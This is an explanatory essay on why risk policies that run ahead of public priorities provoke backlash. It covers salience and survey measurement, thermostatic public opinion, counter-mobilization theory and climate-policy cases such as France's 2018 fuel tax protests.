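# Public backlash when risk policy runs ahead of public priorities

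## What it means for risk policy to run ahead of the public

Governments tax, ban, license and inspect to reduce risks such as floods, epidemics, unsafe medicines, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. The specialists who advise them often rank a risk far higher than most voters do. When a government follows the specialists' ranking, its policy runs ahead of public priorities, meaning that it acts on a risk sooner or more strongly than voters' concern about that risk would lead one to expect. Street protests have ended some of these policies within weeks, and lobbying campaigns or the next election have ended others. Still others have stayed in force for decades while few people knew of them. The problem is to explain why the outcomes differ and how much of that explanation a government could know beforehand.

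### Support, salience and intensity

"What the public wants" can refer to support, salience or intensity, and these can point in different directions. Suppose that a council proposes a lower speed limit for a street of forty households. When an official asks whether they favour it, thirty say yes, so *support* for the policy is three quarters. The official then asks which local matter will decide their vote at the next council election, and thirty-eight households name rents, rubbish collection or the school. The speed limit therefore has low *salience*, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. The remaining two households run delivery vans from home and oppose the limit. They attend every meeting, hire a solicitor and promise to campaign against any councillor who votes for it. They show high *intensity*, which is how much a person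 will do or give up to get or stop a policy. Thirty of the forty households favour the limit, but the only two whose votes it could decide oppose it.

National politics has many similar cases. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one topic and vote, donate and protest accordingly. Kustov and Dennison use these groups to explain why gun control and easier legal immigration keep failing in the United States although polls show majorities for both. Similarly, Morris points out in *Backlash, Borders, and Bunkers* (2026) that governments have rolled back climate measures since the start of Donald Trump's second term even though most people want them to do more. Morris thinks the usual theories of polarization, populism and disinformation explain these rollbacks poorly,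 and low salience may not fully explain them either. But the rollbacks do show that public support alone does little to protect a policy.

### Three ways of being ahead

The public may oppose a policy's goal, share the goal but give it low priority, or share the goal but reject the instrument, meaning the particular tax, ban or device the government has chosen.

Opposition to a policy's goal is the hardest kind to bargain with. People who think a risk is invented see no benefit in reducing it, and a rebate does not change that. People can also oppose a goal without suffering any material loss. SoRelle (2025), reviewing Eric Patashnik's book *Countermobilization*, discusses the conservative reaction in North Carolina against anti-discrimination rules for transgender people. The opponents bore no concentrated cost and lost no benefit, but they felt a loss of status.

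When voters share a goal but rank it low, unrelated issues can decide what happens to the policy. Tingley (2025), in *Green Backlash and Democracy*, finds little evidence for commentators' claim that Trump's re-election in 2024 was a revolt against environmental policy, and points to inflation and immigration, which mattered far more to voters. On that reading, voters elected a government without judging climate rules, and it was then free to change those rules as it chose. A low ranking can also protect a policy, because voters do not demand the repeal of a rule they are not thinking about.

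In the 1970s, the US public rejected the method of a car-safety rule but not its goal of helping people survive crashes. The federal government required new cars to have an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver had buckled up. Drivers hated the device, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974, though cars still came with seat belts.

Real disputes do not fit neatly into these positions. Cille Kaiser, who did fieldwork on local conflicts in France and England, says in Utrecht University's *From pushback to progress* that people often do not object to a carbon tax or a wind farm as such. She traces their anger to inequality, imbalances of power or the decline of public services, and the policy gives them an occasion to express it. A population can also be divided among these positions, and people can move from one to another. For example, by 2026 AI mattered to many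 American voters, and much of their anger was directed at the industry. "Shares the goal but ranks it low" therefore no longer describes public opinion on AI as a whole, though it may still describe opinion on particular measures.

A government may be able to save an unpopular policy by changing the instrument or compensating those who pay for it, provided the public shares the policy's goal. If the public rejects the goal, the government has to persuade people, wait or impose the policy.

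### Backlash and ordinary opposition

Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, defines backlash as "a sharp adverse reaction in politics" in Trending Globally's *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024). It occurs when a new law triggers widely noticed resistance among organised groups, voters or the general public, instead of building support for itself as policymakers usually hope. His article *Limiting Policy Backlash* includes mobilization during or after enactment, so a revolt against a bill still under debate counts.

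*Climate policy backlash* (Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), by a research group at Utrecht, finds that scholars of climate politics use the term "backlash" in fragmented and inconsistent ways. The paper describes backlash as abrupt negative pushback among both elites and mass publics. Some scholars explain it as reactionary behaviour, while others see it as the self-defence of organised interests, as emancipation, or as just ordinary politics. The Utrecht group warns against reducing these accounts to one meaning, because an episode can be ordinary and extraordinary at the same time. *Backlash to Climate Policy* (Patterson, 2023), an earlier article by the group's leader, defines backlash more exactly as an abrupt and forceful reaction by a significant number of actors who want to reverse a policy, often by means that break established procedures and norms.

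Backlash is more abrupt than ordinary opposition and reaches more people. When a trade association testifies against every new rule in its field, its opposition is expected, and few people outside the field hear of it. Backlash draws in people who were not opponents before and reaches people who do not follow the subject. Counter-mobilization, which is organised action to stop or reverse a policy, only partly overlaps with backlash. Money, lobbying, protest and new parties can all feed a backlash, but a well-funded lobby can also defeat a bill that most voters have never heard of.

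Some scholars want a narrower definition of backlash. SoRelle asks whether Patashnik's definition includes "run-of-the-mill politics", such as patients organising against the costs of their health plans, and suggests reserving the word for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. In *Conceptualising backlash politics* (2020), Alter and Zürn count politics as backlash only when it aims to return to an earlier social condition, has extraordinary goals and tactics, and has entered mainstream public discourse.

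Both restrictions would exclude relevant cases of backlash against risk policy. Risk regulation usually works by imposing costs, and a definition limited to status would leave out many of the people who pay them. Requiring a backward-looking aim would exclude protest that a policy does too little, such as the reaction to Germany's coal phase-out, which Ksenia Anisimova, also of the Utrecht group, counts as backlash. It is therefore more useful to define backlash broadly, as a sharp, widely noticed adverse reaction to a policy move that goes beyond ordinary opposition. SoRelle is right that this leaves the boundary unclear, and the remedy is to record what happened in each case before arguing over the label.

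Four questions do most of the work:

1. What was the policy move? It may be a proposal, a law, a court ruling or a rise in an existing tax, and it matters what the move asked of whom.
2. Who reacted? The answer should separate those who bore the cost from the parties, firms and media that joined them, and from the wider public.
3. How fast did the reaction come, counting from the announcement and from the day when people first felt the cost?
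4. Did the policy change? Repeal, delay, exemptions and a smaller scope are different results, and so is survival intact.

The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, shows that a backlash can succeed as an electoral strategy but only partly as an attack on the policy. The law obliged people to buy insurance or pay a tax penalty, and it led insurers to cancel some existing plans. Opposition was fierce even before Congress passed it. Republicans took up the cause, which helped them gain more than 60 House seats in that year's midterm elections, but they never repealed the law. Some of the provisions that angered people most are gone, and the attempts at repeal provoked a backlash of their own, as Patashnik recounts. Australia's carbon price fared worse. It took effect in 2012, and Parliament repealed it in 2014 after a long and bitter fight.

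Even if the answer to the fourth question is yes, the reaction may not have caused the change. A court, a budget crisis or a new government with other priorities may have caused it. On the second question, Tingley similarly warns that analysts should isolate the sources of green backlash and not read it into every vote for a populist party.

### How surveys measure priorities

Judging whether a policy is ahead of public priorities requires knowing those priorities, and survey researchers have no agreed way to identify them.

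The oldest method is an open question: what is the most important problem facing the country? Respondents answer in their own words. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that the answers mix two different things, how much an issue matters to a person and how badly matters stand. He starts from a standard model of voting in which each voter gives every issue a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weight is the importance of the issue. The "problem" is the distance between what the voter wants and what the voter gets. In the simplest version the two multiply:

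importance × distance = how important a problem the issue is

The respondent names whichever issue scores highest. Some invented figures for one voter show what follows.

| Issue | Weight | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Defence | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Environment | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

This voter names the economy. If the economy improves, so that its distance falls from 2 to 1 and its score falls to 0.5, the voter names the environment instead, although nothing about the environment has changed and it still has the smallest weight of the three issues. Voters can also stop naming an issue because another one got worse.

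Wlezien found in Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000 that Americans were more likely to name the economy as the most important problem when the leading economic indicators worsened, and foreign affairs when dislike of Russia rose. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that people asked for the most important "issue" instead gave strikingly similar answers, which still mostly reflected how bad things were.

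Open-ended questions also spread answers across many problems. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports that inflation was the most common answer when surveys between October 2023 and May 2025 asked for the single most important problem, yet only 6.1 to 7.5 per cent of respondents gave it. When the top concern draws only about 7 per cent of answers, a 1 per cent share for another risk is weak evidence of how many people care about it.

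A second method is to ask respondents to rate each issue separately, say from "not important" to "very important". Ratings pick up concerns that respondents never rank first, but they don't force a choice between issues, so a person can call everything very important. They may also predict behaviour poorly. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, used ratings from two American election surveys, from 1979 and 1980, to test whether voters gave more weight to the issues they had called important. They found no such difference.

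Forced ranking makes respondents choose between issues by putting them in order or dividing a limited budget among them. In "quadratic voting", the credits needed to vote on an issue rise with the square of the number of votes cast on it, so respondents show how strongly they feel about one issue by how much they give up on others. These methods take time, and the results depend on the researcher's choice and wording of the issues.

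The same people can appear to give a risk very different priority depending on how a survey asks about it. In one survey, 1 per cent of respondents might name flood defence unprompted, 70 per cent might rate it very important, and the average respondent might rank it sixth out of eight issues. An advocate will quote the 70 per cent figure, while an opponent will quote the 1 per cent. Ranking comes closest to measuring salience as defined above, because it compares issues with each other, and ratings are the weakest evidence of salience. None of the three measures captures intensity well, because answering a survey takes little effort. Intensity shows in what people do, such as attending meetings, giving money or changing their vote.

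### Consent and results

A government that moves ahead of its voters has to justify itself, and political theory distinguishes two ways of doing so. Scharpf (2004), in *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats*, observes that the use of public power needs legitimation when it goes against the preferences or interests of the people it affects. Input-oriented arguments appeal to the collective preferences of the governed, while output-oriented arguments appeal to their common interests. In a later paper, *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014), he matches the pair to Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people". Input legitimacy means that people accept a decision because they had a part in it, and output legitimacy means that they accept it because of what it achieves. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds "throughput",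 the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability.

Legitimacy is relevant to backlash because, in Scharpf's account, it persuades people who dislike a decision to refrain from disobedience or violent protest. Patterson puts contested legitimacy at the centre of climate backlash.

In an ordinary democracy, Scharpf argues, policy can be justified both by public support and by its results, and the two justifications reinforce each other. Risk policy that runs ahead of the public has less public support, so it must rely more on results. But successful prevention is hard to see. People notice the tax or the delay, but not the flood that was kept out or the unsafe drug that never reached the pharmacy. Results can also worsen, which weakens an institution that depends on them. Scharpf's 2014 paper reports that average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33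 per cent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, the years of the financial and euro crises.

### The policies that nobody remembers

Collections of backlash cases are prone to selection bias, because famous reversals are easy to recall while policies that lasted quietly get little news coverage. Suppose a historian lists ten risk policies that protest brought down. We can't tell from the list how great a danger protest poses, because that depends on how many such policies governments adopted in the same period. Protest would be a grave danger if they adopted twenty, but only an occasional problem if they adopted four hundred.

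The limited evidence available suggests that most climate policies do not provoke backlash. Anisimova studied responses to carbon taxes, regulations and phase-outs across the rich countries of the OECD and found backlash "quite uncommon", though its impact was disproportionate when it occurred. Patashnik's book draws its catalogue of backlash episodes from *New York Times* articles published between 1960 and 2019, so the catalogue cannot show how many policies avoided backlash. He partly compensates by studying, alongside the fights over health care, trade and guns, changes that drew no backlash, such as the government's rescue of failing savings banks and the decision to let people convicted of drug felonies receive welfare. Without such cases, researchers cannot tell whether a feature causes backlash or is common to all policies. For example, even if every reversed tax was unpopular, unpopularity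 may not explain the reversals if many unpopular taxes survived.

Other cases go unseen because officials fear a backlash. Jasmin Logg-Scarvell, who studies officials for the Utrecht project, observes that growing awareness of backlash can make climate policy overly cautious. If a ministry drops a draft measure because it expects protest, the measure is not counted as reversed or as surviving, and nobody can say whether the protest would have come.

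## How voters and organised groups react to new policy

Officials who drop a measure because they expect protest are forecasting how people will react to it. Political scientists have several theories that could inform such forecasts. Some describe the public as a whole, which tends to want less of a policy after government has supplied more. Others describe the people who lose by a policy and have the means to fight it. The two kinds of theory differ on which policies risk a backlash, and researchers have tested the theories of public opinion far more thoroughly than those of organised revolt.

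### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas, proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat. A thermostat calls for heat while the room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. On Wlezien's model, people likewise call for more of a policy while they have less than they want, and the calls fade as government supplies it. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, write the model as a subtraction:

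R = P∗ − P

P is the actual level of policy, such as spending on flood defences, and P∗ is the level the public wants. The *relative preference*, R, is P∗ − P, so people want more when R is positive and less when it is negative. Surveys almost always measure R rather than P∗, because their questions are about whether government is doing too much or too little. So when a poll shows falling support for "doing more", people may have lowered their ideal, or policy may have moved closer to it.

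Suppose a town has five residents, each with a fixed view of how much the town should spend on flood defence per household per year. Their preferred amounts are £20, £35, £45, £60 and £80, an average of £48. The town then raises its spending in two steps.

| Spending (P) | Average ideal (P∗) | R | Want more | Want less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £48 | +£18 | 4 | 1 |
| £40 | £48 | +£8 | 3 | 2 |
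| £50 | £48 | −£2 | 2 | 3 |

The share of residents who want more spending drops from 80 to 40 per cent, although all five want the same amount as before. The local newspaper could misreport this as the town turning against flood defence. In a vote between £50 and the old £30, the residents with ideals of £45, £60 and £80 would choose £50 because it is closer to what they want, so the increase would survive by three votes to two. A majority can therefore think a policy has gone too far while a different majority prefers it to repeal.

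To test the model on real data, researchers need many years of surveys and budgets. They cannot observe P∗, so they use stand-ins for it, such as consumer confidence, unemployment or the size of the economy, and estimate this equation:

Rₜ = a + B₁Uₜ + B₂Pₜ + eₜ

The subscript t marks the year, U is the stand-in for the public's ideal, a is a constant and e is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficients B₁ and B₂ show how much relative preferences move with the stand-in and with policy. They also convert units, since R is usually in percentage points and P in dollars. If the public behaves like a thermostat, B₂ is negative, meaning that more policy goes with weaker demand for further policy when the stand-in is held constant. If B₂ is zero, people have not noticed the change in policy or do not care about it.

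### Spending and opinion since the 1970s

Wlezien and Stuart Soroka have tested the model on government budgets in the United States, Britain and Canada. Soroka describes two American examples in the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). In 1980 the public wanted much more defence spending. Ronald Reagan increased it, and demand for further increases fell over the next several years. In the early 2000s many Americans thought their taxes were too high. Fewer thought so after George W. Bush cut them, and the belief declined most among the richer taxpayers who benefited from the cuts.

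Van Hauwaert and colleagues compared American opinion on public spending with federal budgets from 1976 onwards. They used the General Social Survey, which asked Americans 31 times between 1973 and 2019 whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various programmes. For education, the environment, health and welfare, they calculated net support for more spending by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little". An extra $100 billion of spending across the four fields, in 2012 dollars, was associated with a drop of about two points in net support. Economic growth raised support. Growth, spending and the president's party together accounted for about half of the variation in opinion over time.

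When the same study controlled for total social spending, spending in a particular field had no reliable effect of its own on public opinion, apart from hints of one in welfare. Opinion on education spending responded to neither total social spending nor education spending. Americans seem to react more to the general direction of government than to what it does in one field. A modest environmental programme could therefore lose support because the government has expanded health care, or grow with little public opposition when the government is cutting elsewhere.

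The level of policy the public wants also changes over time. Wlezien says in the interview that US spending has to grow by 2 to 3 per cent a year in real terms to keep demand for more from rising. Support for expanding an unchanged risk policy may therefore grow even if nobody has campaigned for it.

### How people find out

Most voters could not say what their government spends on anything. But Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019), in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, argue that for the model to hold, people need to know only whether policy is going up or down, and that they can pick this up from the news. The researchers collected 602,168 articles on defence published in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1980 and 2015, and used software to find sentences in which a word for spending appeared beside a word for "more" or "less". For each fiscal year, they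 subtracted the downward mentions from the upward ones. The result matched the direction of change in the defence budget in 29 of 36 years, and its correlation with the size of the change was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match.

About 1,350 people recruited online each read two of the articles, and their judgments of whether spending was rising tended to agree with the software's. In national election surveys from 1982 to 1992, people's impressions of defence spending tracked the accumulated coverage. The link was strong among those who followed the news most and absent among those who followed it least. People who thought spending was rising also wanted less of an increase.

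Coverage unrelated to actual budgets also affected opinion. Neuner and colleagues estimate that if reporting in the 1980s had followed spending exactly, the public would have perceived larger increases and wanted less spending. Their figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment that varied what people read and measured what they then wanted.

Soroka and Wlezien later extended the method to 17 newspapers and six television channels. They found the chain from policy through news to opinion in defence, welfare and health, but not in education or the environment. Soroka says every outlet did a fairly bad job of showing whether environmental spending was rising or falling. This seriously limits how well the thermostat model can be applied to risk policy, much of which concerns the environment. All of this evidence also comes from budgets, whereas governments often tackle risks with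 bans, licences and taxes. People can notice some of these measures without news coverage, as when drivers see the effect of a fuel tax in the price at the pump.

### When the parties give the cue

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues doubt that most people follow the direction of policy. They propose that people use a shortcut, which they call the implied thermostat. Americans know roughly that Democrats expand government and Republicans shrink it, so they infer the direction of policy from the president's party. The Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy insurance came from a conservative think tank, and the whole plan resembled one that a Republican governor had introduced in Massachusetts. Voters still regarded it as a liberal law because a Democratic president championed it and Democrats passed it.

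*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier paper by the same team (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), shows how this produces swings in public opinion without any voter changing their mind. If a third of voters stand to the left of both parties, a third between them and a third to the right of both, only the left-hand third wants government to do more under a Democratic president. Under a Republican, the middle third joins them, and the share rises from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent. It falls back when the Democrats return.

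The shortcut works only where the parties regularly disagree, so the team divides issues into three types. On *party-cue* issues, such as taxes, health care and business regulation, opinion should swing against the president's party. On *nonpartisan* issues, such as space exploration and national parks, it should not, because voters learn nothing about them from a change of president. On *culture-shift* issues, such as equal rights for women, black Americans and gay people, the public's preferred level of policy (P∗ in Wlezien's equation) moves in one direction for decades as individuals change their minds and younger generations replace older ones.

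Coggins and colleagues checked this against opinion series that run for 30 years or more. They measured how far liberal opinion moved each year and reversed the sign under Republican presidents, so that a negative average meant movement away from the party in power. The average was negative for 20 of 21 party-cue issues, and significantly so for about half of them. None of the ten nonpartisan issues or three equality issues showed significant movement away from the party in power. The researchers sorted the issues by their own judgment and fairly describe the results as illustrations of a pattern. Gun control and the environment, both party-cue issues, moved in the expected direction but too weakly to rule out chance.

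Researchers disagree about why the public responds to policy on some issues and not others. Soroka and Wlezien expect a response wherever the public cares enough about an issue. Coggins and her co-authors object that a great many people care about crime and Social Security, the public pension, yet there is no thermostatic response on either. They attribute this to the parties usually offering similar policies on these issues. The 2025 spending study supports a mixture of the two views. Net support for more spending was about three points lower under Democratic presidents, but the response to spending itself hardly weakened when the researchers accounted for the president's party.

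### Two Supreme Court rulings

In 2015 the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. A simple thermostat model would predict some movement against same-sex marriage, since policy had jumped in a liberal direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Which Political Victories Cause Backlash?*, a blog post that compares polls around several political victories, finds no clear turn against it. That fits the culture-shift account, under which the public's ideal was rising along with policy. Survey wording could be hiding a reaction, because a question about whether same-sex marriage should be legal measures something closer to P∗ than to R. Coggins and her colleagues considered that objection for equality issues in general, and found that many of their questions did ask whether government should do more or less, and that opinion on these issues still trended upwards.

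American opinion on abortion had barely moved for decades when the US Supreme Court ruled in 2022 to end the constitutional right it had recognised in 1973. An article in Columbia Gorge News about the book *Not Going Back* reports that in 1975 Gallup found 54 per cent of Americans supported legal abortion in certain circumstances and 22 per cent supported a complete ban. In 2021 the figures were 48 and 19 per cent. After the ruling, opinion moved towards abortion rights, and according to Astral Codex Ten it moved about as much among Republicans as among Democrats.

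It is less clear how much of that movement the ruling caused. Pollitik's *POLICY MOOD RING*, which combines many survey questions into one series, shows support for more liberal abortion policy rising gradually from about 2013 until the ruling and then levelling off. It attributes this to people reacting for years to new state restrictions and a changing Court. Whichever timing is right, the abortion case supports Wlezien's original model better than the implied thermostat, the version based on the president's party. Under the implied thermostat, opinion should have been drifting in a conservative direction in 2022, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, but people seem to have reacted to what was happening to abortion law.

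### When concern about the risk itself falls

People might become less worried about a risk once their government acts on it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic Response* argues that this happened with climate change in the United States. Between 2008 and 2010, around the start of Barack Obama's presidency, the share of Americans who told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun fell from 61 to 50 per cent, and the share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 35 to 48 per cent. Party loyalty can hardly explain this, because the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about global warming fell from 58 per cent in 2007 to 36 per cent in 2011. Concern then rose around the time of Donald Trump's first election.

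The timing fits the thermostat model only loosely. According to the essay, concern had been falling for two years before the recession and was climbing before the 2016 election, so both swings began before the presidency changed hands. Congress also never passed the main climate bill of Obama's first term. If Americans were reacting as the model describes, they were responding more to debate and expected policy than to any rule in force.

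### Who organises, and when they can

Public opinion's thermostatic response to policy is slow, even where it works as described. In the series that Coggins and her colleagues used, opinion on the overall scope of government moved away from the president's party by about 0.8 points a year, or some six points over an eight-year presidency. A shift that gradual would not produce mass protests. Patashnik's account of counter-mobilization starts instead from the policy and the people it affects. A sharp reaction is likely when people can see that they are losing something, are able to organise, and have an opportunity to act.

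*Limiting Policy Backlash* names two motives for backlash: people expect to lose materially, or they believe a policy fails to respect a group's values. Patashnik's book *Countermobilization* adds overreach, where a policy goes further than its political support allows, and threats to arrangements people value.

A ban on building in a flood plain shows how the conditions work together. When the council publishes its map, landowners inside the flood-plain boundary can see at once that their plots have lost value. Many of them already belong to a farmers' or builders' association with an office, a lawyer and a mailing list. If a council election is six months away, they can campaign against the ban in it. The families the ban will save from a flood in twenty years do not know who they are, and they have no association. The council could weaken the landowners' motive to oppose the ban by compensating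 them, or publish the map just after an election so that they have to wait longer for the next one.

Patashnik argues that a backlash weakens a policy's supporters and makes later expansion less likely, even if the policy survives. His advice to reformers includes waiting until a programme is well established before making it more redistributive, and noticing when a reform threatens people's social identity as well as their income.

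The theory that groups revolt when they face a loss, can organise and have an opening to act is easier to apply after a revolt than before one. Any group that has just brought down a policy has managed to organise, and somebody looking back will find a loss and an opening. A fair test needs to include policies that survived as well as those that were reversed. It also needs revolts by people who were not organised beforehand, which would show that the ability to organise can develop during the conflict.

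### What contested climate policies had in common

Comparing many policies can supply some of the missing cases. *Unraveling the conditions for post-adoption contestation over hard climate policy* (Anisimova and Patterson, 2025) covers 27 national climate policies that OECD countries adopted between 2009 and 2022. It draws on 62 structured interviews with experts, along with media reports, policy documents and existing datasets.

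Their method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, scores each case from 0 to 1 on how far each condition is present and how far the outcome occurred. A policy might score 0.8 for "demanding" and 0.3 for "contested", for example. The method then identifies combinations of conditions that regularly occur with the outcome, and allows for the possibility that different combinations can lead to the same result.

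Backlash mainly arose when people saw a policy as both demanding and unfair. Some cases also involved political polarization, a lack of concern about climate change, or a failure to inform people about the policy. Climate Matters' *What causes political backlash against climate action?*, a summary by communication researchers in Hamburg, concludes that governments should spread the burden fairly and explain any compensation with concrete examples of what different households will receive.

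Lack of concern about climate change is the study's closest equivalent to policy running ahead of public priorities, and it appears only as an additional condition in some of the combinations. A low public ranking of the risk therefore does not seem to provoke backlash against a climate policy by itself. This finding deserves some caution because the study relies on perceptions of unfairness, and a bitter dispute can persuade people, including the experts who look back on it, that a policy was unfair. The sample also leaves out measures that opponents stopped before adoption.

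Germany's proposed motorway speed limit met opposition even though it would have added only a few minutes to most drivers' longer journeys and cut transport emissions by about 4.6 per cent. Grünwald and Patterson traced how this opposition formed, in a study that the Hamburg researchers also summarise. Opponents called the limit symbolic, an attack on freedom and an attempt to exploit the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Politicians and established news media used these arguments far more often than citizens did in online discussions, where dependence on the car for work was at least as prominent. A policy that places little burden on people can evidently still become contentious if prominent people treat it as a question of liberty, which is closer to Patashnik's motive of disrespect than to a reaction against a heavy burden.

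Patterson, Anisimova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reactions to policy action* that backlash arises when a policy clashes with its setting economically, culturally or practically, and that the mix of these clashes differs between countries. In Mexico, for example, poor and insecure households who felt the direct effects of carbon pricing resisted it, and the policy also revived an ideological dispute over economic liberalization. The framework can describe almost any backlash, so it is more useful for comparing cases than for forecasting them.

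### What each account predicts

For a government about to introduce a new risk policy, the accounts lead to different forecasts, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Account | Forecast | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | After a large, well-reported increase in policy, demand for more declines gradually in all groups, and it recovers if government cuts back. | Demand for more stays the same after an increase that everyone has heard of. |
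| Party cues | Opinion turns against the governing party's side on issues where the parties regularly disagree. | Opinion swings against a policy that the main parties share. |
| Counter-mobilization | A sharp reaction comes from groups that see a loss, can organise and have an opening. | Such groups accept the policy, or people with no organisation revolt. |
| Demanding and unfair | Disputes follow policies that ask a lot of people and seem to spare others. | A light or evenly shared burden causes a lasting dispute, or a heavy and unfair one does not. |

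All four accounts imply that a heating-fuel levy paid by every household and opposed by one party is at risk, so its failure would reveal little about which account is right. A rule that makes six chemical firms pay for outside inspectors is a better test. Few voters would hear of it, and most of those who did would not find it demanding or unfair, so the accounts based on public opinion predict calm. Patashnik's conditions predict a determined campaign against the rule with hardly any public anger, because the firms know what it costs them, share a trade association, and will eventually have an election or court case in which to challenge it.

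The forecasts also differ for a policy that demands a lot from everyone and that both main parties support, as emergency measures often do at first. Neither party gives voters a cue to oppose it, but Anisimova and Patterson's results imply that it will avoid backlash only as long as people believe others are doing their share.

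## The French fuel tax and Canada's carbon price

In France in 2018, many people who paid the carbon tax did not believe that others were doing their share. The tax is part of the duties on petrol, diesel, heating oil and natural gas, and the rate for each fuel depends on how much carbon dioxide it releases. It started at €7 per tonne of CO₂ in 2014 and had reached €44.60 by 2018. The government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022, but mass protests ended the increases. Canada introduced its own charge on fuels in 2019 and kept it for six years. It returned most of the revenue to households, a design that many economists recommend as fairer and more likely to win public support.

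### A few cents a litre

The next French increase, due on 1 January 2019, would have added about €10 to the price of a tonne of CO₂, or roughly 2.9 cents to a litre of petrol including VAT. Diesel was to go up by about 6.5 cents a litre, because the government also wanted to raise the lower duty on diesel to the level of petrol. *French attitudes on climate change, carbon taxation and other climate policies* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) puts this extra increase on diesel at 2.6 cents a litre in each year from 2019 to 2021.

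Douenne and Fabre, in *Online Appendix — Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, give national figures for car use that allow a rough estimate of the cost. A quarter of French households drive 20,000 km a year or more, and median fuel consumption is 6.5 litres per 100 km. For a rural driver who matches both figures, the sum is:

20,000 km ÷ 100 × 6.5 litres = 1,300 litres a year

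1,300 litres × €0.065 = €84.50 a year for diesel

1,300 litres × €0.029 = €37.70 a year for petrol

A household with average distance and consumption would have paid about €57 more for diesel or €25 more for petrol. These amounts are modest, but further rises were due every year. Including VAT, each carbon tax increase added about 3.4 cents to a litre of diesel, and each step towards the petrol rate added 3.1 cents. Four carbon tax increases and three steps towards the petrol rate would have added about 23 cents a litre by 2022, or some €300 a year for the rural diesel driver. Anyone who heated with oil or gas would also have paid more for heating.

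Fuel prices peaked in October 2018, and a huge number of people signed a petition against them. On 17 November, protesters wearing the fluorescent yellow vests that French motorists must carry occupied roundabouts and toll stations across the country. Hundreds of thousands joined the movement, which continued its roundabout protests daily and marched in Paris on Saturdays. President Emmanuel Macron refused to back down in a speech on 27 November, and that week his prime minister, Édouard Philippe, confirmed the January increase, as the news agency BSS reported. On 4 December Philippe suspended the increase for six months, and a day later the government cancelled it for 2019. The tax has stayed at €44.60 since.

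The reversal took less than three weeks, and no existing organisation led the campaign for it. The protesters found each other on social media, refused any tie to parties or unions, and would not even recognise eight "representatives" chosen in a Facebook ballot. Patashnik's conditions for a backlash fit the protesters only loosely. They could see their loss at the pump, but they built their capacity to organise during the revolt rather than before it.

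### From fuel to taxes and institutions

The protests continued for more than a year after the government abandoned the tax rise. The University of Montpellier's *The Fuel Behind the Yellow Vests* counts 65 Saturday protests, known as "acts". Emmanuelle Reungoat, a political scientist there who surveyed protesters on site, says their focus moved within a few weeks from fuel prices to unfair taxes, then inequality, then the country's institutions. Many lived in small towns, suburbs or the countryside, worked as carers, nurses or manual workers, and had to drive to work at their own expense. Many had never protested before.

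In a speech on 10 December, Macron responded to the wider demands with a higher minimum wage and tax relief for pensioners and for overtime. *Support falls for France's 'yellow vest' protests*, in The Guardian Nigeria, reports that most people liked the measures, but that viewers of the speech were evenly split in one poll on whether he had been convincing, and 59 per cent in another said he had not. He then opened a Great National Debate, which ran from 15 January to 18 March 2019 and covered tax, democracy and the organisation of the state as well as ecology. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, reports some 10,500 meetings and nearly two million contributions. Eight in ten people thought the debate was a good idea, though 68 per cent were unsure that anything useful would come of it.

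Representatives of the yellow vests set up a rival online platform, the "Vrai Débat" (True Debate), according to *Un discours et un public "Gilets Jaunes" au coeur du Grand Débat* (2022). Saujot and Francou (2023), in *Ecology and climate*, cite an analysis of the contributions in which people called on the state to regulate, protect and redistribute rather than leave the environment alone, and to ask more of the wealthiest.

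The complaint about fuel became a complaint about taxation. The protesters understood fairly well who paid and where the money went, which were the two points that mattered most to them. Douenne calculated that, relative to income, the fuel tax increases from 2016 to 2018 weighed 2.6 times more heavily on the poorest tenth of households than on the richest tenth. Over the same period, the government cut taxes on labour and capital, which mainly benefited people with high incomes, especially those at the very top. Most of the carbon revenue went into the general budget, which led people to suspect that the climate was a pretext. Airlines paid no such tax on kerosene.

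### A scheme that would have left most people better off

Economists' standard remedy for a carbon tax that hits the poor hardest is to divide the revenue equally among all adults. Richer households spend a smaller share of their income on fuel but use more fuel, so they pay more tax in euros and receive the same dividend. Douenne and Fabre (*Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, 2020) tested this "tax and dividend" on a representative sample of 3,002 French people in February and March 2019, during the protests.

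The scheme added €50 per tonne to the carbon tax. Respondents read that petrol would cost 11 cents more per litre, diesel 13 cents more, gas 13 per cent more and heating oil 15 per cent more, and that every adult would receive €110 a year. A couple who drove an average petrol car an average distance would pay about €97 more for fuel and get €220 back, leaving them more than €120 ahead if they heated with electricity. A couple who also heated a 90-square-metre house with oil would lose around €100, because their heating would cost about €224 more by the researchers' formula.

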